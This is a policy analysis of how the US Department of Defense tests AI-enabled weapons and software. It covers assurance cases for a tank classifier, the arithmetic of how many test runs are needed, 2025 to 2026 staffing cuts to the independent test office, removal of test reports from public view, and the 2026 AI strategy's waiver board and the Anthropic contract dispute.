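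Its remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. The usual test designs can still estimate the average. For the worst case, testers search for failures as an enemy would, using the result of each test to choose the next. They may also be able to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, to establish how large an error can be. Automated searches need a simulation that the department has accepted as realistic enough, so a program without one may have only an estimate of average performance.

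Engineers usually measure reliability by the time between failures, but software doesn't wear out, and the timing and size of a learned model's errors are unpredictable. The guidebook therefore recommends keeping the whole history of a system's failures and performance, and giving decision makers more of it than usual.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September and states that it "is not a directive". It covers military systems that act physically and independently, whether their decisions come from machine learning or from complex written rules. It does not cover software that only advises a person. The problems it lists include requirements that are inconsistent, subjective or impossible to test. It also warns that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers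 and testers. The methods it recommends include continuous testing, deliberate attacks on the system, and further tests after the military has accepted it.

### An assurance case for a tank classifier

Both guidebooks recommend assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about a system to the evidence for it. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked in the AI office, proposed a process for building these cases. Programs are not required to follow it.

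Assurance cases are meant to fix a problem with separate reviews, which is that a system can pass each one and still be dangerous. Security testers may look for ordinary software flaws without considering that a slightly altered image could fool the model. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts without asking what false sensor data could make it do. A single argument that draws on all of the evidence makes such gaps easier to see, and it may also spare developers from repeating similar tests for different offices.

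The process has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The developers describe the system, its mission and the limits of its use. They write the claims, decide what evidence would support each one, and settle who will review it.
2. **Establish.** They test the system, fix what they find and test again, until the people with a stake in it accept the main claim.
3. **Maintain.** After fielding, they monitor the system. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears.

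The main claim for every system is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will do what its users intend without creating unacceptable risks. Suppose, for example, that a model marks tanks in daylight video from one type of drone over open farmland, and an analyst checks each mark before anyone acts on it. The main claim might rest on five narrower ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
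|---|---|---|
| The model finds most tanks and rarely mislabels other vehicles | Precision and recall on images the developers have never seen | The images resemble what the drone will see |
| It works in the complete system | Flights with the real camera, computer and radio link | Troops receive the configuration that flew |
| Analysts catch its mistakes | Trials in which ordinary analysts face planted errors | They stay as alert in routine work as in a trial |
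| An enemy cannot easily fool it | Attacks by a red team with decoys, netting and altered images | The enemy's tricks resemble the red team's |
| Someone will notice if it gets worse | A working monitor, and a rehearsed return to the previous version | Somebody learns the right answers in the field |

The assumption most likely to fail is that the test images resemble what the drone will see, since seasons, locations and enemy camouflage change. According to the February guidebook, testing can miss this failure because a model trained on unrepresentative data may appear effective if its test data are unrepresentative too. Kapusta and colleagues add that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

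A good assurance case can limit the damage from this weakness, though not remove it, by defining its scope narrowly. If the case covers only daylight over farmland, a commander who wants to use the classifier in snowy mountains can see that nobody has shown it works there. The developers could also monitor the incoming video for snow and warn analysts when it appears.

The framework leaves its users to decide what level of performance or risk is acceptable, which test methods to use and who fills each role. The system's developers set the criteria by which others will judge it. A team that wants approval will naturally look for evidence that supports its claims, and a long, well-organized argument can make weak evidence look stronger. The process includes a review but does not require independent reviewers. An assurance case is most useful when a skeptic reads the column of assumptions, and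 someone has to give that skeptic the time and authority to object.

### How many runs are enough

CDAO listed "how much test is enough?" among the questions that AI makes harder. For the simplest tests, in which each run either succeeds or fails, elementary statistics gives part of the answer.

Let *r* be the reliability that a program wants to demonstrate, meaning the share of runs that succeed. If the system's true reliability is exactly *r*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *r*ⁿ. A worse system has a smaller chance. To be confident at level *c*, testers need enough runs that a system below the standard would pass with a probability of no more than 1 − *c*:

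*r*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *c*

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(*r*)

To show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, testers need 29 runs without a failure (2.996 / 0.105, or about 28.4, rounded up). At the same confidence, 99% reliability takes 299 runs and 99.9% takes 2,995, about ten times as many for each tenfold cut in the tolerated failure rate.

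"95% confidence" means that a system below the standard would pass such a test at most one time in 20, not that the system has a 95% chance of being good. A good system can also easily fail, since a model with a true reliability of 95% has only about a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. Planners can allow for this by accepting one failure, but then they need 46 runs instead of 29, or 473 instead of 299.

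The formula is valid only if the runs are independent. A thousand frames of one tank on one afternoon are closer to one run than to a thousand, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The system must also stay the same throughout the test, and testers must decide beforehand what counts as success. Most importantly, conditions must occur in the test in the same proportions as in use.

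An enemy can break that last assumption on purpose. Suppose that 5% of test runs involve tanks under netting, and the model misses all of them but finds every other tank. Its reliability is 95%, so a report that it exceeds 90% would be correct. If the enemy then puts netting over every tank, the model's reliability falls to zero. A test of average reliability, however large, cannot protect against an enemy who chooses the worst case, which is why the guidebook recommends that testers search for failures separately.

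Testing each condition separately helps but requires more runs. To show 90% reliability in each of four settings, such as summer, snow, dusk and netting, testers need 29 runs without a failure in each, or 116 in total. These runs cost almost nothing on stored images, but with real drones, vehicles and crews they may cost more than a program can afford. Many programs will have to accept a weaker claim or rely partly on simulation.

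### When the model changes

If developers retrain the classifier after 299 clean runs, the count strictly speaking restarts at zero. Testers could include the old runs only by showing that the two versions behave alike, which for a learned model usually takes more tests. Even without retraining, the model may change when engineers compress it to fit a smaller computer. Manual 5000.101 tells testers to consider that effect.

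When a model is updated, whether earlier test evidence still applies depends on what was tested. In the tank example, the radio link tests probably still apply, but the precision and recall figures do not. The results of the trial with analysts may not apply either, because the new version may make different mistakes from the ones the analysts learned to catch. An assurance case helps by showing which claims relied on the old model. But the framework requires reassessment only after "major" changes and lets each program decide which changes are major.

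Model-level tests are quick and easy to repeat. Software can run the old and new versions on the same images in hours, and a person can then inspect the cases where they disagree. This is the best argument for tools like JATIC. These tests do not replace field tests, however, and repeating 299 field runs every month would mean about ten a day. Retesting became a more pressing problem when the 2026 strategy set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

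Repeated use also makes the secret test data less independent, even if no images leak. If developers hear that version 3 missed tanks under netting, they will add netting to the training data, and version 4's better score will partly reflect the hint. The manual says the independent set should grow over time, so somebody has to keep collecting and labeling new images for as long as the system is in service.

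For some systems, engineers can avoid part of the problem by using runtime assurance, which the September guidebook recommends. A simpler, well-tested program monitors the complex one and takes over if the complex one is about to break a safety limit. Evidence about the simple program remains valid when the complex one changes. This works well for keeping a drone inside a boundary, because that rule is easy to verify. But nobody can write a simple rule that detects a wrongly labeled tank, because such a rule could replace the classifier itself.

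### What two outside studies found missing

The National Academies' consensus report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) came out before the manual and the guidebooks. An expert committee examined testing in the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. The committee mainly asked how to achieve sufficient confidence in an AI system and how much testing that requires over the system's life.

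The National Academies found that the department could not yet incorporate AI successfully, and would not be able to without significant improvements in testing. They wanted leaders to make testing a priority and spread it across a system's whole life instead of dividing it into separate developmental and operational phases. They also proposed a "champion" for AI testing, with experience in both AI and testing, who could make changes on behalf of the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs. The champion would set out the responsibilities of the many organizations involved.

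*Safe and Effective* (March 2025), a policy study by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes eight recommendations on design and testing. Wallin found that testers lacked shared simulation tools, measurable standards for the department's AI principles, and reliable information about which parts of a system contain AI. He also wanted test safety rules to reflect the fact that crashing an uncrewed system costs money but may not kill anyone. Relaxing such rules where nobody is at risk would let testers do more runs, which the arithmetic above shows they need.

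At the report's launch, Wallin gave an example of what happens when operators join a project late, recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Software from the research agency DARPA beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot on board, the unusual maneuvers that had impressed its developers were often the reason the pilot switched it off. The simulations did not test whether a pilot would let the software fly.

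The department's guidance already addressed several of these points, at least on paper. Manual 5000.101 continues operational testing after systems enter service, as the National Academies had asked. It also tells testers to help program managers write contracts that give the government access to models and training data, which addresses much of Wallin's concern about hidden AI. Both guidebooks urge early testing, and the February guidebook tells testers to put AI in front of users early and often. JATIC supplies common tools for testing models, but not the shared simulations of terrain, friendly forces and enemies that Wallin wanted.

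The guidance does less to settle what should count as AI. Wallin recommended identifying systems by the features that make them hard to test, because a broad definition would include old, well-understood software. The February guidebook roughly follows this advice by excluding programs that follow rules written by people. But the manual includes models as simple as decision trees and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. Wallin also worried that the department would slow itself down by treating a personnel system like a weapon. The manual accounts for this concern by tying the amount of testing to the risk.

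There was little progress on making the principles measurable. The manual requires programs to demonstrate that a system is "equitable" or "traceable" without giving a number or a test for either. No manual or guidebook could provide the champion, either. Manual 5000.101 puts nobody in charge of the whole effort and divides the work among the test director, several Pentagon offices, program managers and the services' testers.

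At the same launch, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that AI updates in wartime might come within "hours and days", too fast to send each one back to a central test organization. He suggested training people in combat units to test updates themselves, perhaps with a special patch to show they were qualified. The manual gives units no such role and leaves retests to program managers and the services' test organizations.

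## Cuts to the independent test office, 2025 to 2026

Manual 5000.101 had been in force for less than six months when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the office that issued it. In a memorandum of May 27, 2025, he told the operational test office to stop any work that was redundant or not required by statute. The order cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and eliminated all but one of its positions in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career civil servants. Military Times (2026) reported that it also ended contractor support within seven days. The rules for testing AI depend on this office to approve plans, observe tests and refuse exceptions for the programs on its oversight list.

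### The department's case

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. The 96 lost posts would account for less than $30 million of that, even at $300,000 each, so most of the saving had to come from contractors and the office's other spending. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking for the studies behind the cut and the savings estimate. They wrote that the department had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had a role in the review (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

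There are reasonable arguments for a smaller office. It does not normally run tests itself, so the services' own testers could carry on without it. In January 2025, before the memorandum, the U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Response* (2025) argued that the services should manage and carry out the testing of new technology, to keep authority, responsibility and resources together. But it also acknowledged the importance of oversight from the Secretary's staff, so it should not be read as a request for these cuts.

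Hegseth made a broader argument in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. He meant that the department would accept more failed purchases so that troops were less likely to go to war without the equipment they needed. Delays do lead to deaths, and a test office that considers only the weapon it is testing can easily overlook them.

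GAO's December 2025 audit gave the department some support, finding that its test policies did not consistently reflect leading practices for developing products quickly. For example, the policies for major programs and the middle tier, which together account for most weapons spending, largely omitted involving testers early. However, GAO recommended rewriting the policies, and involving testers early takes more of their time. By mid-August 2026 the department and the services had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to Warren and Norcross.

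The office's recent results suggest that its oversight uncovers faults that matter in combat. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2025 it had enough evidence to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective. It found three of 13 suitable for use in the field. These samples are small, but only about half of the systems had passed on either measure over the previous nine years. Hegseth's trade makes sense only if the lost oversight would mostly have caused delay without uncovering such faults, because a fault that nobody finds before fielding adds to the operational risk he wanted to reduce.

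### How many people the office lost

GAO published the most detailed staffing figures in June 2026. They count authorized civilian posts, whether or not anyone held them.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
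| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table's May 2025 column adds up to 89 posts, but the office had 126 authorized civilian posts. The table has no rows for two directorates abolished in the reorganization, which probably held many of the other 37. The later columns match the official totals of 30 and 45. Of the original 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense. The figure of 94 staff in early coverage appears to count people rather than posts. It may include military officers, whom GAO left out of its totals, and it may date from a different week. Estimates of the cut range from just over half the office to about three-quarters because they use these different starting points.

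The office issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a temporary funding law paused layoffs across the government in November. By September it was already back up to 45 authorized posts. Cyber assessment regained nearly all its posts, but land warfare had five of its 19 left.

The staff shrank more than the workload. The office had about two programs on its oversight list for each authorized civilian post before the cuts (265 programs for 126 posts) and nearly four afterward (173 for 45). Its action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They pointed especially to gaps in electronic warfare.

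The remaining staff also lost standing. The former deputy directors ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the services' weapons buyers. The office replaced them with action officers who did the deputies' work on top of their own and had no supervisory authority. The director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputy roles into more senior supervisory posts.

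Ending contractor support caused more immediate problems. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, manages the department's raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, action officers had trouble getting the data for about two months, just as they were taking over programs from departing colleagues. They also lost some of the secure workspace they needed for classified programs. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own data repository, so that a contract dispute or budget cut cannot block access to the data again.

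### What this did to oversight of weapons

GAO concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee testing, and that there was a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. It did not identify any that had. Much of the evidence comes from action officers, who had an interest in describing the cuts as harmful. But the staffing figures support their account, and the department gave GAO only technical comments on the draft.

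In at least one recorded case, DOT&E missed a test. In August 2025 the department's interoperability testers assessed the cybersecurity of its cloud-based office software, a version of Microsoft 365. DOT&E could not observe the assessment "due to staffing shortages" and planned to review the testers' report later. Reviewing a report is still a form of oversight, but observers can notice shortcuts and unrealistic conditions that testers leave out of their reports.

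The office issued fewer reports per month after the memorandum, although its annual totals do not show an obvious collapse. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 test plans, up from 65 the year before, and issued 43 reports, down from the 47 in DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. That fiscal year began in October 2024, nearly eight months before the memorandum. Of the 43 reports, 36 are dated between October and May, seven are dated June or July, and none are dated August or September, so the average fell from 4.5 a month through May to fewer than two a month afterward. Some of the drop may be seasonal, and a single year's dates cannot separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of losing data.

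The oversight list had stayed between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell to 173 in fiscal 2025. Not all of that 92-entry drop resulted from the memorandum. The office had dropped a family of Army trucks in March 2025 because their testing was complete. It also merged some entries and removed programs that the services had canceled. In July it removed a chemical detector whose design had stabilized, although some retesting remained. It removed other programs because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. No public breakdown shows how many programs left the list for each reason, so it is unknown how many left because nobody had time to oversee them.

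Normal turnover was much lower, however. In fiscal 2024 the office added 25 systems and removed 26. The new list came out a week after the confirmation hearing for the nominee to run the office, as Congress was leaving for recess, according to *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* in the trade publication Defense-Aerospace. Senators could not, therefore, question the nominee about the published list at the hearing.

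The office already oversaw few middle-tier programs. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these fast-moving programs, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. The department is moving more of its weapons buying to this route, where the office's involvement is mostly up to the director.

### AI specialists and AI programs

The evidence about AI expertise is much weaker. GAO's staffing table does not identify AI specialists, and no public document appears to show how many the office had or what happened to them. The best clue is that one of the two abolished directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It would have been a likely place for AI expertise and for drafting manuals. Its staff may have left or moved to other parts of the office.

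In March 2025, two months before the cut, the office completed a report for Congress on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. In its next annual report, DOT&E wrote that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems required workers with expertise in software integration and data analytics. It planned to study the whole department's test workforce to find gaps in fields including emerging technology. The department was already short of such people before 2025, so these statements do not prove that the memorandum caused the shortage. But a thinly staffed office will find it harder to judge whether a program has chosen sensible triggers for retesting a model, or whether the program's secret test data are independent.

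The clearest case of an autonomous system leaving the oversight list is a family of Army drones called Air Launched Effects. They are launched from another aircraft and are meant to find enemy air defenses, act as decoys, jam communications and carry out lethal attacks. They can work alone or in a swarm that redistributes its tasks when it loses a member, and they can complete an assigned mission without an operator directly intervening. The first prototypes had only decoy and sensor payloads.

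The office had put these drones on its list in February 2023, when they were a middle-tier program. That tier called for an operational demonstration, which the Army scheduled for the summer of 2024 but canceled because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the Army moved the effort to the route for urgent needs, and the office dropped it from the list, citing the change of route, although the demonstration had not taken place.

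The director could have kept the drones on the office's list despite the change of route, because the office's published criteria cover any weapon that provides a critical combat capability, and the list includes programs on several purchasing routes. The office removed them less than two months after the memorandum, but nothing public shows that a lack of staff influenced the decision. The Army also had a sensible reason to change routes, because the new one lets it issue drones, learn from their use and issue better ones.

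Other uncrewed systems disappeared from the list without a clear explanation. DOT&E's September 2024 list includes the Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vehicle and a large underwater drone, but the September 2025 list includes neither. The Navy may have canceled or merged them. The September 2025 list also omits an Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, although DOT&E approved a test strategy for it during fiscal 2025.

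Several important programs stayed on the September 2025 list, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters; the Navy's Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle; and TITAN, an Army ground station that gathers sensor data for targeting. The office approved TITAN's test strategy that year. The list does not show how much AI each program contains, so outsiders cannot calculate whether AI-heavy programs left the list at a higher rate than others.

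### What Congress did

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganization "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. He also worried about oversight of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Terrill it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. He expected Golden Dome's space-based interceptors to do badly in real tests. His suspicion remains unproven, and Golden Dome was on the oversight list in September 2025, four months after the cut.

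Congress responded to the memorandum in section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to make sure that each year's budget request is "sufficient to enable the Director to fulfill the duties and responsibilities" set by law. The request must also cover contracts with federally funded research centers, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the department is not meeting these requirements. They may be right, but the wording they quote sets no minimum for staff or funding, and GAO made no formal recommendations. The department can claim that a small budget is sufficient, and Congress would have to settle the dispute by appropriating more money or writing a more specific law.

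The same act may increase the office's workload. For programs on the oversight list that use section 218's alternative test pathway, the act replaces advance approval of test plans with continuous evaluation, which requires more analysts. This change also weakens the office's power to delay programs.

Appropriators separately gave the office 60 days from the enactment of their fiscal 2026 law to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times. In June it was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry, more than a year after Hegseth had set its staffing level.

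GAO also asked Congress to consider whether the director has enough say over staffing. In their August letter, Warren and Norcross asked which programs the office had dropped or added since the list reached 173, and whether the services or defense companies had influenced the removals. They also asked how the office would measure its own performance if automation and AI took over some staff duties.

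### The reports leave the public website

In early July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page linked to annual reports going back to at least 2000 and to a public oversight list dated May 14. By July 31 the annual reports were gone. The office's director, Amy Henninger, had ordered their removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The office moved 25 years of unclassified reports to a network that requires a Common Access Card, the department's identity card. DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) page now requires the card too, so the public can no longer check which programs have left the list.

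A department official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. In a statement quoted by the watchdog group POGO, the department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture".

The concern is plausible. A single report may reveal little, but software can now compare thousands of pages, connect a radar's faults with those of the ships that carry it, and follow both over decades. Human analysts could always do this, but more slowly. However, the department had already published these reports, which weakens its explanation. Foreign intelligence services have had years to download them, and POGO has posted its own copies. Direct links to the files on the department's website still worked on August 17.

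Withholding future reports could protect more, because they will describe new faults, but the public would also lose more. The annual report is one of the few public sources on whether a weapon works, and the office used it to disclose the test it was too short-staffed to observe. Without it, outsiders would have to rely mainly on GAO, congressional hearings and leaks.

According to Terrill, the law requires the department to publish online the annual reports it sends to Congress. If the main report is classified or otherwise restricted, the director must also give Congress a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". It is therefore hard to justify requiring an identity card to read that version. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer their questions by August 26. There appears to have been no public reply. The next annual report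 is due by January 31, 2027. Even if the office keeps it off the website, members of Congress could publish the unrestricted version themselves.

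## The 2026 strategy that put speed first

On August 14, 2025, less than three months after Hegseth cut the operational test office, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the AI office down a level. Its chief, who had reported directly to Feinberg, would now report to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Feinberg wrote that the move would bring AI strategy, development and use under one official and speed up delivery. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". It quoted Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who thought the force would take the message to be "This isn't a priority".

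For AI as a whole, Shanahan's fear did not come true. Within five months Hegseth had made AI one of the department's main goals and given the office seven flagship projects. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said the office no longer had to run its own business office and could concentrate on delivery. Cameron Stanley, who became its chief in January, told a House subcommittee in May that he had never seen it "more empowered". Both men work for Michael and would have found it hard to complain in public, but the office's projects grew quickly.

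The change was less good for oversight. Access to the Deputy Secretary had been the AI office's main means of influencing the services. Michael, meanwhile, took on conflicting responsibilities. He is responsible for spreading AI, the developmental test office reports to him, and he votes on whether autonomous weapons may enter formal development. In January 2026 Hegseth also told him to set up a board that can waive test rules. One official can now settle disputes between developers and testers quickly, but those disputes may never reach anyone whose main job is to doubt the system.

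### Testing and the "blockers"

Hegseth signed the AI strategy on January 9, 2026, and promoted it that month in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. The six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026) orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Its seven "pace-setting projects" range from drone swarms and AI agents for battle management to chatbots for office staff. Each has a single leader who must demonstrate progress every month.

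Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, network approvals, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the inhibiting policies. Read literally, though, the phrase about testing could mean removing whatever stops programs from getting their tests done, such as a shortage of test ranges. He said in the speech that "we are blowing up these barriers", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

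His subordinates have used both meanings. In the May session, transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, Michael complained that new companies get stuck waiting for time on test ranges. Owen West, then the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, listed "testing and evaluation that delay technology delivery" among the barriers his unit was removing.

Hegseth also required the AI office to track how fast projects deploy, how often people use the systems, and how the systems affect missions, and to rank projects "by speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. He did not ask for error rates or the number of faults found. Mission impact might reflect some failures, but a popular tool that is often wrong could still score well for a long time.

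### What the board can waive

The strategy's most direct threat to testing is a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Michael was to establish. It can waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Hegseth did not list those requirements, but the legal source of each check is a fairly good guide to which ones the board can waive, since a Secretary's memorandum outranks the department's own rules but not a statute.

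| Check | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational test of a major program | Statute | No, only Congress can |
| Test director's report before full-rate production | Statute | No, only Congress can |
| Live-fire tests | Statute | No; the Secretary may, after certifying the reasons to Congress |
| Test director's access to raw data on the alternative test pathway | Statute | No, only Congress can |
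| Operational demonstration of a middle-tier program | Instruction 5000.98 | Yes |
| Operational test of software that is not a major program | Instruction 5000.98 | Yes |
| Secret test data, required metrics and retest triggers for AI | Manual 5000.101 | Yes |
| Approval to run software on military networks | Mostly department policy | Largely, though federal information security law still applies |
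| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapons directive | Unclear; the directive reserves waivers for the Deputy Secretary |
| Responsible AI Toolkit and test guidebooks | Advice | Nothing to waive |

Congress wrote the testing laws with large, expensive weapons in mind, while nearly all the checks designed for AI are the department's own rules. The board could therefore waive almost every test requirement for a cheap targeting program on the software route at one meeting. For programs on the oversight list, the law requires the test director to approve their plans, so the director could insist on a test that the board had waived. But Congress removed that requirement for programs on the alternative test pathway three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy.

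The hardest question is whether the board can waive the senior review. Hegseth's order is later and comes from a more senior official, so it could override the Deputy Secretary's exclusive right to grant waivers. But a general phrase in a strategy is a weak basis for setting aside a specific rule about lethal weapons. If the board did waive the review, the department might argue that it had no duty to tell Congress, because the notification law covers waivers under the directive, not the strategy.

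No public record shows that the board has waived any requirement, including a test requirement. Michael, Stanley and West testified for more than an hour in May without mentioning the board, and no lawmaker asked about it. This is weak evidence that the board is inactive, because the strategy does not require it to publish its decisions or even record its reasons. A program office might also drop a requirement informally once it knew a waiver was available. Some waivers could become public in the test director's next annual report, which must cover them.

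Programs may not often need to ask the board for a waiver. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI program through the planning stage of the software route, looking for instructions wherever it had to produce a document or make a decision. They found consistent support for cybersecurity and modular design, but weak or missing directions on training data, model traceability, retraining and declining performance. Much of the advice on these subjects was in supplementary documents, which a busy manager can miss without seeking a waiver.

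### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also told the AI office to arrange with vendors to get the latest AI models to troops within 30 days of public release. A vendor's ability to support this is now a main criterion for buying models.

The rule conflicts with how the department approves software. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney writes that permission to run software on a network routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three military departments. The Army may also need a separate approval for each setting, such as an office network and a disconnected computer in the field. The board could help a particular program past these steps, but Courtney calls it a reactive mechanism that handles obstacles one at a time and creates no permanent process for the next model to use.

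He would prefer a certification that every service accepts, with levels of scrutiny that depend on risk. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's evidence. They would still need to test the model on turbines, but they could reuse some of the work on the software. Removing this duplication would save time without dropping a check, and it is a better target for cuts than the tests themselves.

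The 30-day rule applies equally to models that draft memos and models that help choose targets. Thirty days may be plenty for a memo-drafting model, because software can run thousands of test questions overnight. It is very short for a targeting model, because showing 99% reliability can take 299 field runs without a failure, and analysts have to learn the new version's mistakes. The test rules in Manual 5000.101 do not solve this problem, because they exclude generative AI, the technology behind most of the models that vendors update so often.

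### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

Companies that sell AI models usually attach policies on how customers may use them. Hegseth wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military use. He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

This removes an outside check on the department. The autonomous weapons directive binds the department's staff but is not a statute, so a use that violated it might still be "lawful" under the contract. The supplier would then have no right to object.

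Anthropic's dispute with the department was about this kind of limit. Its model, Claude, was already part of military operations. During the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command used it through Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Anthropic would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and by late February the department had issued an ultimatum. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, had a possible role in the standoff, according to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

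The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm.

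The department has a good argument that the government, rather than its suppliers, should make these decisions. Voters can remove a government that misuses force but have no similar power over a software company, and a supplier could change its terms in the middle of a war. Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how much they relied on Anthropic and that they could lose access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

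The argument is weaker on whether the government's own rules can adequately replace contract limits. The department can rewrite the autonomous weapons directive whenever it likes, and the directive does not cover surveillance or software that recommends targets. A contract limit was one of the few restrictions the department could not waive on its own. Congress could resolve much of this by writing limits into law, which would apply no matter who supplied the model.

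### A new meaning for Responsible AI

Hegseth's strategy also redefines Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He told the audience at SpaceX that the term now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department would use securely and within the law, and that the days of "equitable AI" were gone.

A system can meet this definition and still fail three of the five principles the department adopted in 2020. A truthful, secure and lawful model might be impossible to trace, unreliable outside narrow conditions, or hard to switch off. The strategy neither mentions the principles (Defense One, 2026) nor revokes them, and both the autonomous weapons directive and Manual 5000.101 still require programs to follow them. But Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so the principles'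 future depends on how the office carries out that order. Few people there were available to defend the principles, given the Responsible AI vacancies that Oliverio reported.

Dropping "equitable" may change less than Hegseth's rhetoric suggests. The principle was meant to minimize bias, which in software that recognizes tanks could mean doing worse on vehicles or terrain that were rare in the training data. Engineers will still want to find such bias because it is a problem of accuracy as well as fairness. The department's software rules of September 2026 call for tools that flag "unintended bias".

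The new demand for truthfulness is harder to apply. Hegseth gave the AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", another main criterion for buying models. He wrote that ideological "tuning" must not interfere with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". This has little meaning for software that steers a drone. It can be reasonable to ask of a chatbot, though people will disagree about the right answers to political questions.

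### Does delay cost more than mistakes?

The strategy's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not estimate either risk or explain what he meant by "alignment". In AI research, the word means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended, but officials also use it for agreement between offices.

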